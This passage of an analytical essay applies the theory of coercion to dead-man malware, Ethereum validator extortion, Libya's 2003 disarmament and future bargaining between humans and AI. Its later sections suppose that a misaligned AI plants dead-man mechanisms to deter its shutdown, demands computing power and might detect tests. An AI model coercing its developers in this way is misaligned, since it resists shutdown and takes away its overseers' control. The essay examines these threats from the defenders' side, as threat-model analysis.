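Perimeter may also have reduced the risk of a launch on a false alarm. Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate are under pressure to launch at the first warning, but they can wait if they trust a system like Perimeter to retaliate for them. A dead-man mechanism can therefore benefit its owner without deterring anyone, though this is little help to an extortionist, who needs the victim to change its behaviour.

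### What a dead-man mechanism needs in order to deter

These cases suggest that a dead-man mechanism deters only if the target knows about it, believes it works, cannot disable it, and can avoid the harm by complying.

Suppose that the mechanism would cause a loss of H and that complying costs the target D. Let w be the probability, in the target's view, that the mechanism exists and works. A target that resists has a chance d of disabling the mechanism first, so its expected loss is w(1 − d)H. A target that complies pays D, but there is still a chance s that a working mechanism will go off anyway, so its expected loss is D + wsH. Complying is the better choice if

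w(1 − d − s)H > D.

A target that doesn't know about the mechanism has a w of zero and will never comply. Suppose H is 1,000, D is 100, w is 0.8, d is 0.3 and s is 0.05. The left side is then 520, so the target should comply. If the target can copy its disks first, which raises d to 0.9, the left side falls to 40 and the target should resist.

None of the five cases clearly met all the conditions:

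| Case | Did the target know? | Did it have reason to believe it? | Could it disable the mechanism? | Could it avoid harm by complying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu's code | No | No | Yes, if it had known | Yes, by keeping his account active |
| Perimeter | No | No | Probably not | Yes, by not attacking |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Only after researchers reported it | Yes, after the reports | One computer at a time | Only by letting the worm continue |
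| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Yes, if it read the label | Partly, since a label is easy to copy | Yes, by copying the disk first | Only by leaving the thieves a login |
| Jigsaw | Yes | Yes, because files disappeared | Yes, once researchers had found out how | In theory, by paying |

All of these mechanisms except Jigsaw required the target only to refrain from doing something. Compliance is easier when the target doesn't have to act, and the mechanism can detect it automatically. Jigsaw required a payment, so a person or program had to detect the payment and stop the deletions.

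### False triggers

A mechanism that triggers when a signal stops can go off by accident because it cannot easily distinguish between the possible causes. Tokens expire, and careful companies replace them on a schedule, so an administrator who had never heard of Mini Shai-Hulud could have wiped a colleague's files by replacing a token during routine maintenance. Based on the code GitLab published, the November worm could apparently destroy the files on a computer with no npm credentials as soon as it failed to find usable GitHub credentials. A strict office firewall might have triggered this. Lu's employer could have set off his code by mistakenly disabling his account.

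The risk of a false trigger grows the longer a mechanism has to run. A chance of 0.1% a day becomes about 31% over a year. In the example above, raising s from 0.05 to 0.31 cuts the left side of the condition from 520 to about 310. The target then has more reason to spend the year looking for a way to disable the mechanism. The extortionist also loses from an accidental trigger, because it destroys whatever he was holding hostage and he gets nothing in return.

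Schelling argued that the risk of an accident can make a threat credible. A target may not believe that an opponent would deliberately start a disaster that hurts both sides, but it may well believe that the opponent could lose control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it works much like the temper of Selten's kidnapper. It gives the target a reason to comply only if giving in would end the danger.

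Perimeter's designers made a mistaken launch less likely by requiring the leadership to switch the system on and by leaving the final decision to the officers in the bunker. But this also made retaliation depend on whether those officers would launch.

### Extortion that a contract enforces

Software can sometimes also bind an extortionist to his promise. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined a possible case involving Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*. They warned the Ethereum Foundation about it and left the practical details out of the paper.

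Ethereum relies on validators, who check transactions and lock up a deposit of 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator appears to cheat, the network confiscates part of the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. Each validator has one key for its daily work, which has to be online, and another for withdrawing the deposit, which can stay offline. A thief who steals only the working key can't take the deposit but can misuse the key to make the network penalise the owner.

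Under the rules in force in 2023, the fixed part of the penalty was 1/32 of the deposit, or 1 ether. The second part was a fraction of the deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits that the network had recently slashed. An owner with a single validator would have lost little more than 1 ether. But if an operator had a sixth of the network's validators and the thief could get them all slashed, the second part would have taken half of the operator's deposits, and with a third of the validators it would have taken all of them.

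Unlike Volt Typhoon, such a thief can prove that he has the key without helping the owner stop him. He does this by using the key to sign an agreed message. The owner can't replace the key of a running validator. Leaving the network takes at least 27 hours, or much longer if many validators are leaving, and the thief can trigger the penalty at any point during the wait.

A smart contract, a program on the network that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met, can make the promise binding. The owner deposits the ransom R in the contract, and the validator begins to leave. The contract pays R to the thief if the validator gets out without a penalty, and returns it to the owner if the network slashes the validator. Once the money is deposited, the thief therefore has reason to keep his word even if he never plans to extort anyone again. The owner should be willing to pay anything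 up to the penalty, less the cost of raising the money.

The arrangement works because the contract can check whether the validator has exited without being punished, and because the exit is irreversible. The owner can then start again with a new key that the thief has never had. By contrast, no contract could check whether a gang has deleted every copy of a stolen file.

Small changes can ruin the bargain. For example, if the contract pays when the validator applies to leave, instead of when it has left, the thief can take the ransom and still trigger the penalty. Bhudia and colleagues also consider a simpler deal, in which the owner keeps the validator running and pays the thief not to misuse the key for a fixed period. The thief can demand more when the period ends, and he can never prove that he has destroyed his copy of the key. An owner who foresaw this would never pay more in total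 than the penalty, so each payment would have to be small. Bhudia and colleagues think criminals may try this version anyway, because inexperienced victims might pay nearly the full amount the first time.

The contract does less to make the threat credible. If the owner refuses to pay, a calculating thief will trigger the penalty only if it earns him more than it costs. The network's reward for reporting a cheating validator might cover his costs, but someone else may report it first. If he would lose even a little, his threat is empty unless he wants a reputation for carrying out threats. Bhudia and colleagues expect the cost to be small enough for the threat to remain credible.

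They also describe automatic punishment after a missed deadline. That would remove the thief's choice only if he couldn't switch it off. A smart contract needs an outside service to trigger it, so the owner would have to believe that the thief had no control over that service.

Ethereum has since become less vulnerable to this kind of extortion. Bhudia and colleagues suggested lowering the fixed penalty while keeping the part that grows with the number of offenders. In May 2025 an upgrade cut the fixed part to 1/4,096 of the deposit, so the owner of a single validator now has little to fear, though large operators are still exposed.

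### Could an AI use a dead-man mechanism?

A misaligned AI that expected its developers to shut it down could threaten that a shutdown would trigger damage. It would do some parts of this better than the criminals who built Shai-Hulud. It could watch many systems at once and respond at any hour. It could move its footholds while defenders searched for them, which would lower d in the condition above. It could also check why a signal was lost, so that an expired password or a power cut didn't set off the harm, which would lower s.

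That judgment makes the threat less credible, because a dead-man mechanism is a commitment only because nobody has to decide whether to carry out the threat. If an AI decides case by case, its developers can hope that it will hold back once retaliation can no longer save it. A simple program would not hold back, but it couldn't tell a shutdown from a power cut. The AI could leave the decision to copies of itself running elsewhere, but they would face the same choice, like the officers in the Soviet bunker.

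Defenders can also study an AI in ways they can't study a human extortionist. GitLab learned what would set off the worm by examining a copy of its code. Developers who have an AI's weights can run copies of it in simulated networks and see what it tries to plant and where. This would improve their chances of finding the real mechanism, but it wouldn't be reliable. A copy may suspect a test, as Claude seems to have done in some of Anthropic's blackmail scenarios. It also won't have a record of what the original has done since the two separated, unless the developers can recover the original's memory or logs.

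Isolating an AI is harder to judge, because cutting it off from the network stops it from giving new orders but could also set off a mechanism that acts when a regular signal stops. If the threat is to data, defenders can copy the data first and then disconnect everything, much as Kurmi advised the worm's victims to do. A threat to physical equipment of the kind that Volt Typhoon had reached would be harder to neutralise, because defenders can't back up a pump or a transformer. They might have to disconnect the equipment itself and run it by hand.

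The AI would have most trouble convincing people that complying would keep them safe. If they let it keep running, it would have to maintain its mechanisms without accidents for as long as the arrangement lasted. If they agreed to some other demand in return for the AI removing the mechanisms, they couldn't check that it had removed them all. The AI might not be able to remove them all, because an order to stand down can't reach a program on a disconnected computer. A contract like the one for Ethereum would help only if the release were visible and final, which it would be for few threats against a power grid or a hospital.

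Spare mechanisms would make this worse. Suppose defenders have a 70% chance of finding any one mechanism, and each has a 1% chance per year of going off by accident. With one mechanism, the defenders will probably remove the threat. With ten, the chance that they find them all is only about 3%, but the chance of at least one accident in a year is almost 10%. With a hundred, the chance of an accident rises to 63%. An accident would harm people even though they had complied, and they would then have much less reason to go on complying.

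## Libya's disarmament: whether giving in buys safety

A company that pays a ransom loses money, but it can usually resist the next demand about as well as the first. Some concessions also weaken the side that makes them relative to the other, which may then have less reason to keep its promises. Libya took this risk in 2003, when it gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

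### The bargain of 2003

Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to acquire a nuclear bomb. His scientists struggled, but in 2003 Libya's leaders thought they were only a few years from success. Sanctions had helped cut oil production to half its 1970s peak. The political scientist Reid Pauly reconstructs the talks that followed in *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025).

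Qaddafi feared that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, the United States might use the admission to justify an attack, as he thought it had done with Iraq. Libya asked for non-aggression pacts, but the Americans and British replied that it had to disarm before they would guarantee anything.

In October 2003 the United States and Britain intercepted a ship carrying uranium enrichment equipment to Libya. They told Libya privately instead of announcing it, and Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had convinced his father they weren't looking for an excuse to attack. The interception also showed Qaddafi that they already knew much of what he would be confessing.

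On 13 December American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The threat to Qaddafi looked more serious than ever, but he hesitated and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him too. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned him and promised that the British and American governments would respond positively if he disarmed. Libya announced its decision on 19 December, and by September 2004 everything it had bought from its main black-market supplier had left the country. In 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations, and Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other.

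### A broken promise or a new crisis

When Libyans rose against Qaddafi in early 2011, his forces moved to crush the revolt. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO countries began air strikes, and rebels killed Qaddafi that October.

Pauly concludes that both governments broke their word. The case against Britain is clearer, because Britain had put its promise in writing and the United States had not. William Burns, an American diplomat who had negotiated with Libya, credited Qaddafi with keeping his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

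On the other reading, the intervention responded to a crisis that the 2003 talks had never covered. Blair had promised a good response to disarmament, but he had not promised to tolerate attacks on civilians. Pauly's own evidence also supports this reading. According to the memoirs and interviews he cites, President Obama's senior advisers argued about how to prevent a massacre and did not discuss the 2003 bargain. Only a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

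On the second reading, American officials did not plan a betrayal, but this gives little reassurance to a government deciding whether to disarm. A promise forgotten in a crisis protects that government no better than one made in bad faith. Reputation can restrain a powerful state only if someone considers the damage to it before acting, and in this case hardly anyone did.

It is much less clear that keeping the programme would have saved Qaddafi. He gave up an attempt to build a bomb, and his scientists might never have succeeded.

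### What North Korean officials said they learned

In March 2011 a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic" that the United States had disguised with talk of security and better relations. According to PRI (2011), he said a country's own strength was the only way to keep the peace. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that any official in Pyongyang who still favoured giving up nuclear weapons would now keep quiet.

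In May 2018, John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea. Vice foreign minister Choe Son-hui replied that North Korea had made heavy sacrifices to build its strength and avoid Libya's fate. The ruling party's newspaper told its domestic readers that compromise with imperialists was "essentially a death sentence", as Pauly relates in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*.

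Libya can't explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons, because it had already tested them in 2006 and 2009. Its officials also had an obvious interest in citing a case that justified keeping them. And Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's death, so his fate did not make every later American assurance worthless. (The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.)

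### The assurance dilemma

Qaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture illustrates what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In *When Do Threats Work?*, he defines it as a situation where the steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable.

Suppose that the target expects punishment with probability r if it refuses and probability s if it complies. If the punishment would cost it H and the demand would cost it D, it should comply only if

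(r − s)H > D.

Let H be 100 and D be 30. If r is 0.6 and s is 0.2, the left side is 40 and the target should comply. Suppose the coercer then moves an army to the border. This raises r to 0.9, but it also convinces the target that an invasion is probably coming whether or not it complies, which raises s to 0.7. The left side falls to 20 and the target should refuse, although it believes the threat more than before.

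Even a sincere coercer may punish a target that complies. It may use the same sanctions to enforce several demands, or it may learn of new offences from the target's confession. It may also fail to control others who can do harm, as ALPHV's operators failed to control the affiliate who held Change Healthcare's data. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and the city gave in, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late.

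The Americans and British handled these problems fairly well in 2003. They had separated the Lockerbie airliner bombing from the weapons talks, and they kept Israel and Bolton uninformed so that neither could wreck the deal. These measures helped Libya believe the promise, but they could not bind a different American president eight years later.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

Pauly collects estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how researchers count. One explanation is that a target expects further demands if it gives in. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a weak state may refuse in order to protect its reputation for resisting. A strong challenger could compensate the target for the damage to that reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, but tends to underestimate how much the target cares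 about it.

Finland refused Stalin's demands for islands, a naval base and a new border in 1939. The Soviet Union invaded, and after more than three months of fighting Finland gave up more land than Stalin had demanded. The war also killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, which gave Stalin a reason to hesitate before asking for more.

*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that targets gave in more readily when they did not expect the coercer to challenge them again. But strong states' threats may also fail because a stronger coercer has reason to demand more and accept a greater risk of refusal, as Sechser shows in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. A strong state's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that targets distrust its promises.

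Resisting in order to look tough can also be a mistake. Treisman (2004) argues that the usual case against appeasement is far too strong because it ignores that a state's resources are limited. A state that fights every challenger may have too little left for its most important fight.

### An experiment on power and restraint

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) used a survey experiment to separate belief in a threat from belief in a promise. In March 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened to harass American forces if it refused.

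The researchers randomly varied two details in what participants read. One was whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region. The other was whether China had kept to an earlier island deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows how much each detail changed the average answer.

| | China is stronger | China kept its earlier deal |
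|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear change |
| Belief in China's promise (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power thus made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the assurance dilemma predicts, but on balance it made people more willing to give in. A record of restraint made them about 13% less willing to resist, without weakening the threat.

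The effects were small compared with the differences between individuals, and members of the public advising on an imaginary crisis may not think like a government. The overall benefit of power may also depend on how credible the threat already is. The typical participant thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power had plenty of room to make the threat more credible. Cebul and colleagues point out that if people already believed the threat, extra power might mainly make the promise less credible.

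### When a concession changes who is stronger

A concession can also give the other side a new reason to break its promise. The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used this problem to explain some wars. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to today's terms, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. The winner of a war would get all of it, but each side would lose 10 in the fighting. If they are equally strong, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both prefer an even split. A then demands a border fortress and promises to keep the even split afterwards. With the fortress, A would win a war 80% of the time.

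Fighting would then be worth 70 to A and 10 to B. A would no longer be content with 50, and B would have to accept between 10 and 30 to avoid a war. If B foresees this, it does better to fight now for an expected 40 than to hand over the fortress. A may have been sincere, and both sides would gain if A could bind itself, because a war wastes 20.

Smaller concessions are safer. If a concession leaves A with no more than a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth at most 50 to A, so A has no reason to overturn the split. A's reputation could also protect B after a larger concession, but if A could otherwise push B down to 10, breaking its word would have to lose A at least 40 in its other dealings.

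Libya fits this example only loosely, since the United States could easily have defeated it in 2003 too. Disarmament mattered mainly because Libya gave up a nuclear bomb it might have had later. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba but kept the rest of its nuclear arsenal. The United States had secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey, and did so six months later.

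Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that scholars exaggerate the danger because rising states have strong incentives to reassure declining ones. A rising state does have reason to avoid a war before it is ready, but that reason disappears once it is strong, which is when the declining state most needs its restraint.

### A model of bargaining between humans and AI

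Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to a future where AI is far more capable than people. The model has two parties, humans and AI, who bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni uses it to examine when the bargain would leave humans better off than they were before AI.

If the AI doesn't care about people, they have two sources of leverage: the AI may need what they supply, and they may be able to hurt it if bargaining fails. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them, γ the fraction it would lose in a conflict, and x the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before. The AI will accept a deal that leaves them better off only if

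x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose that AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so that humans need only a quarter of them. An AI that can produce 60% of its output alone would give up at most 40% of the resources to keep human help, which is more than humans need. An AI that can produce 95% alone would give up at most 5%, which is too little unless humans could also destroy more than 20% of its output. Destroying that share becomes harder as the AI improves, because damage worth 20 is 20% of an output of 100 but only 2% of an output of 1,000.

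Mohseni then adds a second period. Humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep what they have, or let it continue and bargain again later. Suppose halting leaves each side with 40, while continuing would produce 200 but the stronger AI would give humans only 30. Humans will halt, although both sides would be better off continuing if humans received 60. If the AI could bind itself to that share in advance, humans could safely let development continue.

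The proof shows the value of a binding promise, but not how to make one. Mohseni argues that people should try while they still have leverage. A later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and the AI might be able to outwit those enforcing it.

The evidence about AI here is purely theoretical. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend less on people and bargain harder, but new kinds of human work could stop that dependence from falling. An AI that cared enough about people would treat them well even if they had no leverage, and one that wanted nothing they had could leave them alone.

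### Paying an AI in computing power

An AI extortionist might ask for computing power or access to more systems instead of money. Computing power could let it run more copies of itself and rely less on people. Access to a power company's network would give it something new to threaten. Either concession would reduce the leverage over the AI that had given it a reason to keep its promise.

A ransomware gang that has collected a ransom may come back for more, but it usually has only the same stolen data to threaten the victim with. Giving money to an AI is risky because the AI can use it to rent computers. But banks and suppliers can refuse to deal with the AI, which gives people further chances to stop it.

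Giving in to a threat is most likely to buy safety when it also makes the threat less dangerous. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly gives the example of Turkey's president, who threatened in 2016 to send refugees into the European Union unless it paid towards their care. Paying for them to live in Turkey removed much of the reason to send them. But giving an extortionist more computing power makes the extortionist more dangerous.

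Suppose refusing an AI's demand would certainly bring a loss of 1,000, and giving in would reduce the chance of that harm to 60%. If the harm stayed the same size, the expected loss would fall to 600, and giving in would be worthwhile if people lost less than 400 through the concession itself. But if the concession let the AI do harm worth 2,000, the expected loss would rise to 1,200, and people would do better to refuse even if they lost nothing through the concession itself.

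An AI's record of keeping smaller promises would be little help in estimating that 60%, because it earned the record while it was weaker.

### Possible remedies

People could make small, reversible concessions, such as lending the AI some computers for a week and taking them back if it broke its word. But small concessions add up. In the example of A and B, A would keep its promise after two concessions that each raised its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but not after a third. A has every reason to behave well during the first two, and B may not know where the limit is.

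Some concessions are also harder to reverse than they look. People can switch off a computer they lent to an AI, but they can't take back what it learned or a copy of itself that it sent elsewhere. They could lend it only isolated machines, but it might then have little reason to accept the offer.

Alternatively, an outsider could enforce the bargain, but it would have to be strong enough to punish the AI after the concession, when punishing it would be hardest. Ukraine received assurances when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but they did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea in 2014 or launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. If the only outsider strong enough to enforce the bargain were another AI, people would have to trust that AI instead. Mohseni makes the same objection to relying on institutions in general.

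The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI with these rights could profit from repeated trade with people and would have something to lose by cheating them. Mohseni objects that this works only while the AI gains more from trade than from cheating, and that the gains from trade disappear once the AI no longer needs people. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans.

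Rights might still give a less capable AI a reason not to start extorting people. But it would have to believe that people would respect its rights after it had given up its means of resisting them. In 2003, Qaddafi similarly worried about what the United States would do after Libya disarmed.
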